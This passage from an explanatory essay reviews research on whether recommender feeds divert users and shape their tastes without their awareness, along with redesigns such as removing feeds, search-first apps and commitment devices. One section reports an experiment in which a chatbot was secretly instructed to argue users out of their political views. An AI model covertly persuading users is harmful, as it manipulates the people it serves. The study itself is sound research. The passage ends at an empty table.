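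*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site, in which researchers followed more than 1,000 users for six months and asked them directly about their expectations. For each user, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films that the site rated most suitable into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group. It asked users about films in the second group without recommending them, which brought the films to mind but gave no sign that the site rated them as suitable. It neither recommended nor asked about films in the third group.

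| Treatment of the film | Chance that the user watched it |
|---|---|
| Neither mentioned nor recommended | 1.2% |
| Mentioned in a question | 1.4% |
| Recommended | 3.0% |

Being reminded of a film made little difference, so the recommendations must have done more than draw attention to films. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. Recommendations also led users to look up more details, which changed their expectations further.

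The experiment also tested whether a recommendation affected people's views of similar films. Watching a film changed what people expected of similar ones, but merely receiving a recommendation for it did not.

These measurements directly capture what people expected to like, but they don't show whether anyone's taste changed. MovieLens also doesn't profit from keeping people watching, so its effects may differ from those of a feed that does.

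*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) could be used for a closer test. It records how much people expect to like films they haven't seen and how certain they are, along with their ratings and the recommendations they received. If recommendations only inform people, their expectations should move closer to the ratings they give after watching. If recommendations change tastes, those later ratings should change too. But a change in ratings wouldn't be conclusive, because a person who has seen the site's prediction of four stars may enter four stars without having enjoyed the film any more.

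## What users notice and what they miss

If Maya did come to like tool videos more between January and April, she may not know it. She may understand some things about her feed and miss others, so it helps to consider four kinds of awareness separately.

- **Software selects the feed.** Maya may or may not know that a ranking system chose the axe video and left other items out.
- **A visit has drifted.** While the video plays, she may or may not notice that she came to send a message.
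- **A recommendation affected a judgement.** If the app recommends a film, she may or may not realise that she now expects to like it more.
- **Her tastes have changed.** In April, she may or may not be able to tell that she likes tool videos more than she did in January.

Someone who builds ranking systems for a living knows that software selects the feed, and can still lose an hour to it without noticing.

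### Knowing that software selects the feed

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend called Sarah had shared a public post, and to say whether it would appear in their News Feed. They avoided asking directly about filtering because that could have given the answer away. They also asked whether participants ever missed posts they would have liked to see, and why.

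Twenty-five of the 40 participants (62.5%) did not know that Facebook filtered their feed. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The researchers then showed each person everything their friends had posted over up to a week, next to the posts Facebook had included. Those who hadn't known about the filtering were surprised and angry at first. Because they didn't know about it, many had wrongly blamed their friends for the missing posts, believing these friends had chosen to exclude them.

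The researchers used quotas to match the US population on age, gender, race and socioeconomic status, but did not draw a random sample. Even a random sample of 40 would have left a range of uncertainty from about 47% to 76%.

More people now know that platforms select what they see. Fortune (2018) reported a Pew survey in which 53% of American adults on Facebook said they did not understand well why some posts appeared in their feed and others didn't. In Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), 85% of UK internet users said they knew that algorithms tailor what they see online, up from 81% a year earlier.

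These figures don't form a single trend, because the countries and questions differ. People may also say they know about algorithms when they have only a vague idea of them. Elsewhere in its research, Ofcom measured both people's confidence and their understanding. It found that 82% of online adults felt confident that they could recognise advertising, but only 51% of search engine users correctly explained that the top results, marked "sponsored", were there because someone had paid.

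Fewer people know the details. Only a third of UK internet users, and 19% of those aged 16 to 24, knew about all four methods of collecting personal data that Ofcom asked about. According to *When knowing more means doing less* (2025), young adults who used social media more often tended to know less about its algorithms.

Yet most of the 15 people in the Facebook study who did know about the filtering had worked it out by using the site. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared in their feed much more often than others. This method works when people know whose posts to expect. Maya can notice that her cousin never appears, but in a feed of videos by strangers, she can't tell which strangers the system left out.

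### Noticing a detour while it happens

Even if Maya knows that software picks the videos, she may not notice ten minutes later that she still hasn't sent her message. Some of the people Ahmed and colleagues interviewed did notice the time passing but kept scrolling. "I had that awareness, but I didn't do anything about it," one said. Similarly, the Twitter users who tried Chirp usually dismissed its 20-minute prompt at least once before they used it to leave.

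Many people also know that they overuse their devices. In Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), 67% of respondents said they sometimes spent too long on their devices, and 40% said this happened on most days. The question covered all device use, so the answers can't show how much of this time people spent on feeds, or whether they noticed at the time.

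Interviews are good evidence that people can notice drift and continue anyway, but they can't show how often people fail to notice. Suppose feeds divert 100 visits, and people notice 30 of the diversions as they happen, notice another 30 afterwards and never notice the other 40. In interviews, they can describe only the 60 they noticed, so a researcher would conclude that people notice half of all diversions as they happen, when the true figure is 30%.

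To find what users miss, a researcher would have to record why people opened the app, then interrupt some visits at random moments and ask what they had just been thinking about.

### Feeling the influence on a judgement

People can misjudge how much an algorithm has affected them even when they know it is there. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 120 people watched dots move across a screen for one second and estimated what percentage went from left to right. After 30 attempts alone, they made 30 with each of three algorithms. One was always right, another overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and the third made large random errors in both directions.

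Participants gave their own estimate each time before they saw the algorithm's, so any influence had to carry over from earlier attempts. When they worked with the biased algorithm, their average overestimate rose from 0.62 to 2.66 percentage points. With the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.03 to 13.48 points.

When participants then rated how much each algorithm had influenced them, they rated the accurate algorithm higher than the biased one, although the measured influence of the two was equal. They rated the biased algorithm about the same as the one with random errors, which had not significantly changed their bias or accuracy.

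"Equal" needs some care here, because one algorithm made people more biased and the other made them more accurate. Glickman and Sharot had to put these changes on a common scale to compare them, though two ways of doing so gave the same result. Participants may also have taken "influence" to mean how much they chose to rely on an algorithm. Someone who trusted the accurate algorithm and tried to ignore the biased one could then sincerely report that the accurate one influenced them more.

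This experiment used a judgement task rather than a feed. The question about the dots had a correct answer, and the algorithm openly gave participants an answer, whether right or wrong. Maya's feed doesn't tell her how much she should like axe videos, and that question has no correct answer. The experiment shows that people can underestimate an algorithm's effect on them, but it can't show how much users underestimate the effect of their feeds.

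People also don't necessarily resist an influence when they know it comes from software. In another of the experiments, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average, saw a second opinion and could then change their answer. When an AI system's opinion disagreed with theirs, participants who knew its source changed their answer 33% of the time, compared with 17% for those who believed the AI's opinion came from another person.

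### Open and covert recommendations

*The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (Agudo and Matute, 2021) compared an open recommendation with a less obvious one. Participants first took a sham personality test, and all received the same supposedly personal report. They then saw photographs of fictional politicians or possible dates and rated, from 1 to 9, how willing they would be to vote for or message each one.

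The open recommendation was a badge on some photographs that claimed more than 90% compatibility. The covert one relied on people's tendency to prefer what is familiar, so participants were shown some of the faces four or five times beforehand. The numbers in brackets are the differences between favoured and other candidates, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Setting | Open recommendation | Covert recommendation |
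|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (441 people) | Politics | Worked (0.56) | Not tested |
| 2 (218 people) | Politics | Not tested | No significant effect (0.11) |
| 3 (280 people) | Dating | No significant effect (0.24) | Worked (0.24) |
| 4 (400 people) | Politics | Worked (0.49) | No significant effect (0.26) |
| 4 (same people in total) | Dating | No significant effect (0.21) | Worked (0.41) |

Agudo and Matute suggest that people accept an algorithm's advice on matters that seem objective, such as whom to vote for, but resist it on matters of personal taste, such as whom to date, where a subtle approach works better. The third experiment doesn't clearly support this. Direct advice and the subtle approach both had an effect of 0.24, but only one of the effects was statistically significant. The fourth experiment is better evidence because the difference in pattern between politics and dating was itself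 significant.

"Covert" is also too strong a word for showing someone the same face five times, since the researchers did not try to hide the repetition. They did not measure whether participants realised that it had affected their ratings, so their results show that familiarity can sway people without an explicit recommendation, but not that it did so without their knowledge. Feeds can combine the two methods, since a video labelled "recommended for you" may come from a creator whose face the user has already seen many times.

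### Noticing a change in taste

There is little direct evidence about whether people notice when recommendations change their tastes. The studies of Amazon ratings and the Chinese sleep reminders used records of behaviour. The MovieLens experiment came closer, because participants reported what they expected to like, but they were not asked whether they thought their tastes had changed.

Someone could easily miss such a change. If Maya's taste for tool videos rises by one percentage point a week, no evening will feel different from the one before. By April, she has only her memory of January to compare with, and she may assume she always liked these videos.

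She could also make the opposite mistake, telling friends that the app had changed her when it had only found the tool videos she already enjoyed. To detect either error, researchers could ask her during the April test outside the feed what she would have chosen in January. If tool videos had risen from 20% of her choices in January to 50% in April, but she said she would have chosen them half the time in January too, she would have missed the change.

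Kim and colleagues asked young adults how they thought feeds worked. The participants believed that algorithms relied mainly on engagement, and doubted that engagement reflected what they really preferred. Those who were happiest with their feeds tended to feel in charge of them. "I and I alone curate my own feed and content," one wrote. Even if this person did curate the feed alone, its recommendations might have shaped the tastes they used to do it.

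### Users who train their feeds

Some people know enough about their feeds to try to steer them. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Besides pressing "Not interested", these users clicked on posts to get more of the same or quickly skipped ones they disliked, expecting the system to learn from their behavior. The researchers call such clicks and skips intentional implicit feedback. People used it especially to make their feeds more relevant or more varied.

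The paper opens with the example of Ariela, a design student whose feeds have become repetitive. She skips the kind of video she usually enjoys, hoping Douyin will show her something else. From her viewing log, she would appear to dislike these videos, but she likes them and wants a change. Li and colleagues note that systems can misread such strategies and become less accurate.

Users can also be wrong about how the system works. Eslami and colleagues describe earlier research in which people blocked new mothers on Facebook because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures actually appeared so often because they were popular with other users.

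People have to know that software selects their feed before they can try to train it, but knowing this doesn't guarantee control over the result and may even make them more trusting. In an experiment reported in *Resistance or compliance?* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2025), participants browsed for information that appeared in random order. Awareness of algorithms made them more willing to go along with what they saw, especially if they were looking for something in particular. The researchers attribute this to a greater sense of power and control, although the experiment had no recommendation algorithm for participants to influence.

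The people in the Facebook study also felt more in control after learning about the filtering. When the researchers contacted them two to six months later, most were about as satisfied with their feeds as before, and people had become more active on the site. Some of the control they felt may have been real, since Facebook let users change settings, but the researchers measured only the feeling.

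Interviews with 34 active users show that some treat a feed as something to manage, and that the same person may do this on one visit and scroll without thinking on the next. The interviews don't establish how common it is for users to train a feed deliberately.

### Is hidden influence stronger?

Hidden influence might be especially strong because people can't argue with what they don't notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this idea in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used the researchers' own AI assistant for four weeks before the experiment began.

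For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
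|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Typical amount said about basic income (words per conversation) | 54 | 212 |

The open conversation changed attitudes about ten times as much. The covert effect on the full attitude scale was barely statistically significant, but the 1-point change in support can't be distinguished from zero.

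One reason is that the covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never encountered the argument, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the app to create more openings. Among people who encountered the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

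Timing may explain some of the remaining gap. People answered the final questions right after the open conversation, but they might have seen a covert argument weeks earlier. The covert effect was larger, at 0.099, among people whose conversations had offered a chance to raise the subject in the last 24 hours, but these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

People using the covertly persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely than those using an ordinary one to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

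The results are evidence against assuming that an influence must be strong because it is hidden. But they don't isolate the effect of hiding it, since the covert arguments were also rarer, shorter and less recent. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. The participants' attitudes shifted by 0.168 standard deviations relative to those of people who got a balanced account, and the difference was 0.101 three weeks later. This suggests that the amount of contact with an argument matters a good deal. Researchers could isolate the effect of hiding the influence by giving two groups identical arguments and telling only one group about the chatbot's instructions.

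A feed also differs from a chatbot that argues a case. The chatbot could influence people only when its subject came up and they found its argument convincing. A ranking system chooses items for every screen, and an axe video can hold Maya's attention for twenty minutes without convincing her of anything. She could read a chatbot's argument and dispute it, but a ranking is harder to dispute because it works partly by leaving things out, such as the holiday photo that scored lower than the axe video.

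A small change in political opinion therefore can't show how much a feed can change what people watch or like. Viewers of the Chinese sleep reminders could see the videos, but not what the system may have learned from their reactions.

### When "without awareness" is accurate

In the UK at least, most users now know that software selects what they see, but many don't know how the selection works. Instagram and LinkedIn have begun to show why they recommended certain posts, according to *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues, 2025). These labels explain only the posts a user can see, so they can't tell her why her cousin's post is missing.

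"Without awareness" is also accurate for some visits in which users are diverted from what they came to do, but in others they notice it happening. For judgements, a weaker phrase such as "without knowing how much" is more accurate, because participants in the dot experiment reported some influence but misjudged its size. It is plausible that feeds change people's tastes without their noticing, but this is largely untested. Philosophers disagree on the separate question of whether an influence has to be hidden to count as manipulation.

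How to help Maya depends on what she has noticed. Telling her that software chose her first screen would be useful only if she didn't already know. If she has lost track of the time, a reminder of her message might be enough. But if she remembers the message and keeps watching anyway, more information probably won't help, and the app may have to change what it shows her.

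## What happens when feeds are removed or made to follow stated goals

Researchers have tested whether recommendations divert people by removing the feed, putting it in date order, replacing it with a search box, or steering it towards what users say they want. If Maya still lost twenty minutes to an app that had stopped recommending videos, boredom or habit would be the likelier cause, but if she sent her message and left, the recommendations had probably been part of the problem. However, researchers rarely recorded what each person had come to do, so most of their evidence about diverted visits is indirect.

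### Facebook without the News Feed

Lyngs, Lukoff and colleagues (2020), in *I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted*, recruited 58 Oxford students who felt Facebook often distracted them. Software on the students' laptops logged their Facebook use for six weeks and changed the site during the middle two. One group lost the News Feed. Another had to type why they had opened Facebook. One to three minutes later, their answer reappeared in a banner that kept growing until they pressed a snooze button. A control group got a white background instead of a grey one.

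The changes failed on eight students' laptops, and a few other students dropped out or deleted their logs. That left usable logs from 15 students with reminders and 14 without a feed. The table compares the middle two weeks with the first two.

| | Goal reminders | No News Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling per day | Fell 42% | Fell 73% |
| Median time on Facebook per day | Fell from 27 min 14 s to 15 min 5 s | No significant change |
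| Median visits per day | Fell from 29.4 to 10.6 | No significant change |
| Average length of a visit | No significant change | Fell from 1 min 12 s to 56 s |

Removing the feed reduced scrolling more than the reminders did, but only the reminders significantly reduced total time. Part of the 73% drop in scrolling was automatic, because the home page had nothing left to scroll, although students could still scroll elsewhere on the site.

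The interviews give more detail about diversion. One student opened Facebook, found no feed, wondered "what did I want?" and then contacted the person they had meant to contact. Others still procrastinated but chose more deliberately what to look at. Lyngs and colleagues did not record the goals that students typed, because they feared that people would censor themselves, so nobody knows how many more of their intended tasks the students completed.

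Removing the feed and showing reminders both had side effects. Some students without a feed worried about missing news from friends. Many found the reminders annoying, which explains part of the drop in time spent on the site. One student closed the banners and stayed on the site "just out of spite".

Some of the scrolling may also have moved to phones, where the researchers did not log it. In the reminder group, 86% said the change had affected how they divided their Facebook use between laptop and phone, as did 57% of those without a feed and 6% of the control group. For some this made sense, since they could keep the feed on their phone and work on a laptop without it.

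Taking part in the study may also have made people more careful. Scores on a questionnaire about overuse fell in all three groups, though the fall was statistically significant only in the group with the white background. But the control group's logged time and visits did not change significantly, so taking part is unlikely to explain the whole effect of the reminders.

Some effects lasted through the final two weeks, when Facebook looked normal again. Students who had seen reminders still made only 9.8 visits a day, and those who had lost the feed still reported less passive browsing than at the start. Habit may therefore have been part of why they scrolled before, and two weeks without a feed may have weakened it.

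### Feeds in date order

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger experiment that kept the feed but removed the ranking. During the 2020 US election, a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw the newest posts first. They became less active and spent substantially less time on both platforms.

This is good evidence that ranking keeps people on a platform longer but, as in the two-selves model, time spent doesn't by itself show whether they wanted to stay. Twitter users in the study by Milli and colleagues liked ranked tweets slightly better than chronological ones, so people may have valued some of the time they stopped spending on Facebook and Instagram.

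When posts appeared in date order, people also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. A chronological feed still favours whoever posts most often.

Over three months, the change had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key political attitudes. This counts against the idea that ranking quickly changes people's politics. It is weaker evidence against preference shifts like Maya's, because someone can acquire a taste for old tools without changing her political views. Three months may also be too short to undo the effects of years of ranked feeds.

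### Search first, recommendations later

*SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people are better off when they see recommendations only after asking for them. The researchers built an Android app for watching YouTube videos, and 46 people in the United States who wanted to change how they used YouTube tried three versions of it for a week each.

The Explore version opened on recommendations and played the next video automatically. The Focus version opened on a search box, had no autoplay, and showed recommendations only if the user turned them on. The Switch version let people move between the two at any time. After some sessions, the app asked people to rate how far the session had supported or conflicted with their personal goals, and how satisfied and in control they felt. All the figures below are medians, and the ratings run from 1 to 7.

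| | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Feeling of control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes in the app per week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started per week | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Minutes per video | 6.6 | 10.6 | 9.1 |

People felt the search-first Focus version served their goals better than the recommendations-first version, yet they spent more time in it. They started fewer videos and watched each one for longer. One participant found it funny to have spent longer in the Focus version, but said the quality of that time felt better.

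This result fits what people wanted. Before the experiment, the researchers asked 606 YouTube users what they would like to change, and their answers contained 817 goals. Only 37% were about spending less time, while 51% were about watching more of one kind of video or less of another. If the researchers had measured only viewing time, they would have judged the Focus version a failure.

Some of the Explore version's low ratings may reflect bad search results and dull recommendations, though. The researchers added the word "viral" to every search to make Explore more distracting, and one man couldn't find the Spanish-language music videos he wanted. Explore recommended the most popular videos in the country because YouTube did not give the researchers access to personalized recommendations. Lukoff and colleagues expect that personalized recommendations would have made Explore more satisfying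 but also more tempting.

The order of the versions could also have affected the results. Half the participants began with Explore and half with Focus, but everyone used Switch last, when they knew the app best. Switch scored significantly higher than Focus on satisfaction, but not on goals or control. The researchers also didn't measure how much participants watched ordinary YouTube during those weeks.

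People often started in Focus, searched for what they had come for, and switched to Explore once they had found it. This changes the order of events that caused Maya's trouble. She could send her message from a plain screen, then watch a man restore an axe if she liked.

### Feeds that follow stated wishes

A gentler redesign keeps the recommendations but bases them partly on what users say they want. *How Intention Informed Recommendations Modulate Choices*, a field experiment from 2019, tested this with 105 college students who used a modified podcast app. When they signed up, some got recommendations based on the topics they said they intended to listen to, and others got recommendations that ignored their intentions. The experiment also varied whether the app later offered daily suggestions by collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar histories have chosen.

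Asking podcast app users about their intentions at sign-up increased subscriptions and listening related to the intended topics by more than 24%, even when the app never used the answers again. A podcast subscription keeps delivering episodes, so an early choice probably has more influence in a podcast app than in a feed that starts over with every swipe.

The daily suggestions doubled how much students explored episodes from channels they did not subscribe to, and increased students' satisfaction if the app had first asked about their intentions. Recommendations that learn from behaviour can therefore complement stated goals. The result doesn't show that the students' intentions reliably predicted what they would value later, since a student who signed up to learn economics may have found that she preferred comedy.

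*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts meant to keep up with such changes. Users list topics they want to see more of or avoid. As they scroll, the extension asks small questions, such as whether a video about human culture fits their wish for science facts. If someone dislikes a video game clip after watching several, it may suggest a new topic to avoid.

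Compass, an extension, cannot change YouTube's ranking system, so it gives it artificial signs of a user's interests. If fewer than 6% of a user's recent videos match a topic she asked for, Compass searches for such videos in a background tab, plays them and likes them. Some users of Xiaohongshu and Douyin do something similar by hand, clicking on posts to train their feeds. If YouTube responds too slowly, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed. It also removes videos on topics the user wants to avoid.

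Fifteen people tested the extension over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions. Eight used Compass, and the other seven used a version that let them write the same kinds of preferences but required them to open a separate page to revise them or steer the feed again.

| | Compass (8 people) | Manual version (7 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the feed matching topics they wanted | 49.3% | 20.3% |
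| Share of watch time spent on those topics | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Revisions to preferences per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |

The rise in wanted content shows that the steering worked. Compass users also spent more of their time on these videos than the videos' share of the feed would predict, which suggests that they liked the result. They felt more in control of their feeds. They also rated their scrolling as more purposeful and their time as better spent, but with so few people these two differences were not statistically significant.

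The most striking result is that one group made 92 revisions and the other made one, but only Compass kept showing users questions. A revision could be as small as telling the extension whether a video fitted a topic, and 73 of the 92 were made inside the feed. The gap is strong evidence that people answer questions that appear in front of them, but weaker evidence that they thought hard about their goals.

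Neither group used ordinary YouTube, so the experiment measured the benefit of continual prompting and steering, not of stating wishes in the first place. Barua and colleagues also recruited participants through personal connections, and they describe their results as suggestive. Participants mostly wrote about topics, not about how long or how late they watched, so a feed that followed such requests could still keep Maya up until one watching excellent woodworking lessons.

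### Pauses and pop-ups

Other tools leave the feed unchanged and interrupt the user. When someone opens an app they have chosen to use less, the app one sec shows a message before the feed appears, makes them wait briefly and offers them the chance to turn back. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 one sec users for six weeks. On average, people turned back in 36% of their attempts to open a chosen app.

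People also tried to open these apps less often as the weeks went by. Before the study appeared in a journal, TIME reported a 57% reduction from the two effects together. If people went on turning back 36% of the time, their attempts must have fallen by about a third. The participants had installed the study's app because they wanted to cut down, and Riedel is its developer.

The 36% who gave up did so before seeing any recommendations, so in many cases they probably had no pressing reason to open the app. In such cases habit starts the visit, and the feed can at most prolong it, because there is no original purpose to divert the person from.

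In *Can't Stop*, Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026) spent a week interrupting 104 people in the United States and Britain each time they had scrolled through short videos for fifteen minutes without stopping. Each time, people received one of three interruptions, chosen at random. Half of them stopped within 7 seconds of a pop-up that suggested a break, within 28 seconds when the phone began to vibrate more and more strongly, and within 56 seconds when dark spots gradually covered the screen.

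These medians are calculated over occasions, not people, and they do not measure how much scrolling the interruptions prevented. Every session that reached fifteen minutes was interrupted, so there were no uninterrupted sessions of that length for comparison, and some people would have stopped soon anyway. The researchers also paid participants for each questionnaire, which appeared only once they stopped scrolling, so people had a small reason to stop and perhaps to start again.

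People may not want to keep using a tool that works. In Kim and colleagues' laboratory experiment, which interrupted YouTube Shorts every 20 videos, people who saw a selfie watched about as many videos as people who saw a black screen. But participants rated their willingness to use the app at 5.7 out of 7 with the black screen and 4.0 with the selfie. They said that seeing their own picture without warning embarrassed them.

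*Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well-being outcomes* describes a randomised trial of Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen prompt when people reach a time limit they have set themselves. Participants spent less time on the apps that troubled them most, but their belief in their ability to control their use did not significantly improve. If a reminder is itself an item in the feed, the ranking system can learn from people's reactions to it, which may be how the Chinese sleep reminders ended up keeping people awake.

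### Why people leave the controls alone

Most platforms have buttons such as "not interested", and some now accept requests in words. In December 2025 Instagram began to let users type in topics they want to see more or less of in Reels, its feed of short videos. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. Under Article 27, users must be able to switch between the available versions from the part of the app where the ranking appears. The law does not require the unprofiled version to be the default, to be chronological or to help people do what they came for. A list of the country's most popular videos could qualify, and SwitchTube's participants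 gave their lowest ratings to a version built on such a list.

People seldom use such controls, and the experiments suggest several reasons. The simplest is that people forget about them. Everyone with the manual version of Compass had learned about the controls in an introductory session and knew that researchers were studying them, yet they steered their feeds by hand less than twice each on average. One person forgot that the extension existed, describing it as "out of sight, out of mind". To use a control on a separate page, people have to notice that the feed has drifted from what they want, remember that they can change it, and stop scrolling, all of which are harder when they are absorbed in the feed.

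People also give up when they can't see any effect. A student in the Facebook study kept marking posts as uninteresting, but Facebook kept adding more unwanted ones. Someone who presses a button and sees no change can't tell whether the system discarded the click, misinterpreted it or needs more clicks. Even in the manual version of Compass, where people could write in plain words, one person wondered whether the topics were too vague or too specific.

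A button on a single post is also a poor way to express a goal about timing. If Maya pressed "not interested" on an axe video only because she had a message to send, the system might treat that as a loss of interest in tools in general.

The Oxford students also doubted that Facebook would offer a control that worked, since it earns money from the time they spend there. Researchers and small companies have less reason to keep people scrolling, but their tools depend on access that a platform can restrict.

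Some people don't need the controls. In the survey for SwitchTube, 45% felt in control of their time on YouTube and had no plans to take more control, and 29% named nothing they wanted to change. But the people with the manual version of Compass had written down what they wanted, got much less of it and still left the controls alone. Low use of a control is therefore poor evidence of whether people like or dislike their feeds.

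### When a tool enforces yesterday's goal

Stronger tools avoid the problem of forgetting by removing the user's choice in the moment. At noon, Maya could set her app to lock itself at half past eleven that night. Economists call this a commitment device. A person who expects to be weak later sets a penalty for giving in or makes it impossible. This works well if only her willpower changes by half past eleven.

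Other things can change too. Her friend may have missed the last train and be messaging her through the app. She may have learned that she has tomorrow off, or decided on reflection that a strict bedtime was making her miserable. From the outside, each of these looks the same as temptation, because she is trying to open an app she had set to stay shut. A lock can therefore block a considered wish as if it were an impulse, which is the opposite of the error a ranking system can make.

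A strict lock can therefore do worse than a mild one. Suppose Maya tries to get past the lock 100 times in a year. In 70 of those attempts she is acting on impulse and would regret it, and in the other 30 she has changed her mind for good reasons. These figures and those for the short delay are invented.

| | Impulsive attempts stopped (of 70) | Considered attempts stopped (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
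| Complete lock | 70 | 30 |
| Short delay | 40 | 3 |

If stopping a considered attempt does as much harm as stopping an impulsive one does good, the lock is slightly better than the delay, scoring 70 − 30 = 40 to the delay's 40 − 3 = 37. If it does twice as much harm, the delay is far better, scoring 40 − 6 = 34 to the lock's 70 − 60 = 10. To choose between them, a designer would need to know how often Maya's changes of mind are sincere, which her log doesn't show.

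People's feelings about a tool also depend on who controls it. The student who stayed on Facebook out of spite thought the same reminders would have helped if she had written them herself. Meinhardt and colleagues cite earlier findings that people often dismiss timers or abandon locking apps because they feel controlled.

SwitchTube suggests that a weak commitment can be enough for some people. In the Switch version, users could freely leave Focus mode at any moment, yet they rated it at least as highly as a version that kept them in Focus. Lukoff and colleagues think it worked because the temptation was absent from the opening screen, so people had less to resist. But they also describe earlier research on HabitLab, a tool that offers easy and difficult ways to limit browsing. Its users tended to start with the difficult ones and gradually move to easier ones, while still hoping to go back.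 Each move to an easier one could have been a lapse or a sensible correction of an overambitious plan, and their choices alone don't show which.

Compass deals with changes of mind by asking people to revise their preferences as they go. This keeps the goals current, but it asks Maya while she is scrolling and bases some of its suggestions on what she has just watched. If she accepts a suggestion at midnight to see more tool videos, the extension may record an impulse as a reflective preference and act on it for the next week. She might answer differently at breakfast, and whether that answer should have more authority is a philosophical question.

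Designers could at least measure how often their tools are wrong. An app could let Maya override its lock on some nights, chosen at random, and keep her locked out on the others. The day after each of these nights, it could ask whether she was glad of what happened. If she regretted most of the nights when she got through, the lock would be protecting a goal she still held. If she mostly resented being locked out, the app should ask her for a new goal.

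## Whether a diverted visit is a loss of self-governance

Suppose that at breakfast Maya sets a bedtime, and at midnight she wants to ignore it. The designer of her app has to decide which wish to follow, and that depends on what it means for a person to govern herself. Philosophers have several accounts of self-governance, and whether a diverted visit counts as a loss of it sometimes depends on which account is used.

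The log of Maya's twenty minutes would look the same in all four of these cases:

- She forgets. The message slips her mind when the axe video starts, and she remembers it only after closing the app.
- She changes her mind. She remembers the message, decides that her friend can wait, and goes on watching.
- She wants to stop. She remembers the message, thinks she should send it, and goes on watching anyway.
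- She planned to relax. She opened the app to watch videos for twenty minutes, and always meant to send the message later, from the train.

Nothing diverts her in the last case, which makes it a useful comparison.

### Four accounts of self-governance

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account is about the desires that move people to act. Maya has a first-order desire to watch the video and another to send her message. She may also have a second-order desire, a desire about her desires, such as a wish to be less drawn to videos. A second-order volition is more specific. Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines it as wanting something to be one's will, meaning the desire that succeeds in producing action. In Frankfurt's example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for a drug, to understand it, without wanting to act on it.

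On Frankfurt's account, a person's will is free when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. His unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stay clean, but takes the drug anyway. Brown quotes Frankfurt's description of the addict as a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university teaching page, contrasts persons with "wantons", who have no second-order volitions and don't care which of their desires moves them.

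Michael Bratman thinks that people govern themselves largely through plans and policies, because these connect what they do on one day with what they do on another. Someone who intends to send a message has settled what to do, so she doesn't have to keep deciding. Her intention rules out conflicting options and prompts her to work out the steps, such as checking the arrival time. She shouldn't reconsider unless something relevant changes. A policy, such as watching no videos in bed, is an intention for situations that recur.

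Graff sets two conditions for autonomy. The first is that a person must be able, often enough, to act on reasons that really are good ones. If a dentist could cure Maya's toothache, she has a good reason to see him, whether or not she realises it. But if he bribed his way through dental school and can't cure anyone, she only thinks she has a good reason.

The second condition is coherence. People often have good reasons to do several things, and they make their lives their own partly by choosing in line with their commitments. Graff's Alice might decide to spend her free evenings learning French just because she vaguely feels it would be a good idea. Her decision gives French an importance on later evenings that it didn't have before, and she must then either follow through or knowingly revoke it. Graff cites Bratman on this link between present choices and earlier plans, so the two accounts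 overlap.

Williams (2018), in *The Citizen is the Product*, a chapter of *Stand out of Our Light*, describes three kinds of attention. The "spotlight" is attention to the current task, which helps people do what they want to do. The "starlight" is the ability to be guided by longer-term aims and values, which helps them be who they want to be. The "daylight" includes capacities such as reflection and reasoning, which people use to work out what their aims are. Williams relates these distinctions to Frankfurt's view of the will and offers them as a way to explore the problem, not as a scientific claim.

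### How the accounts judge the four cases

None of these writers discusses Maya, so the table applies their accounts to her.

| | Frankfurt | Bratman | Graff | Williams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
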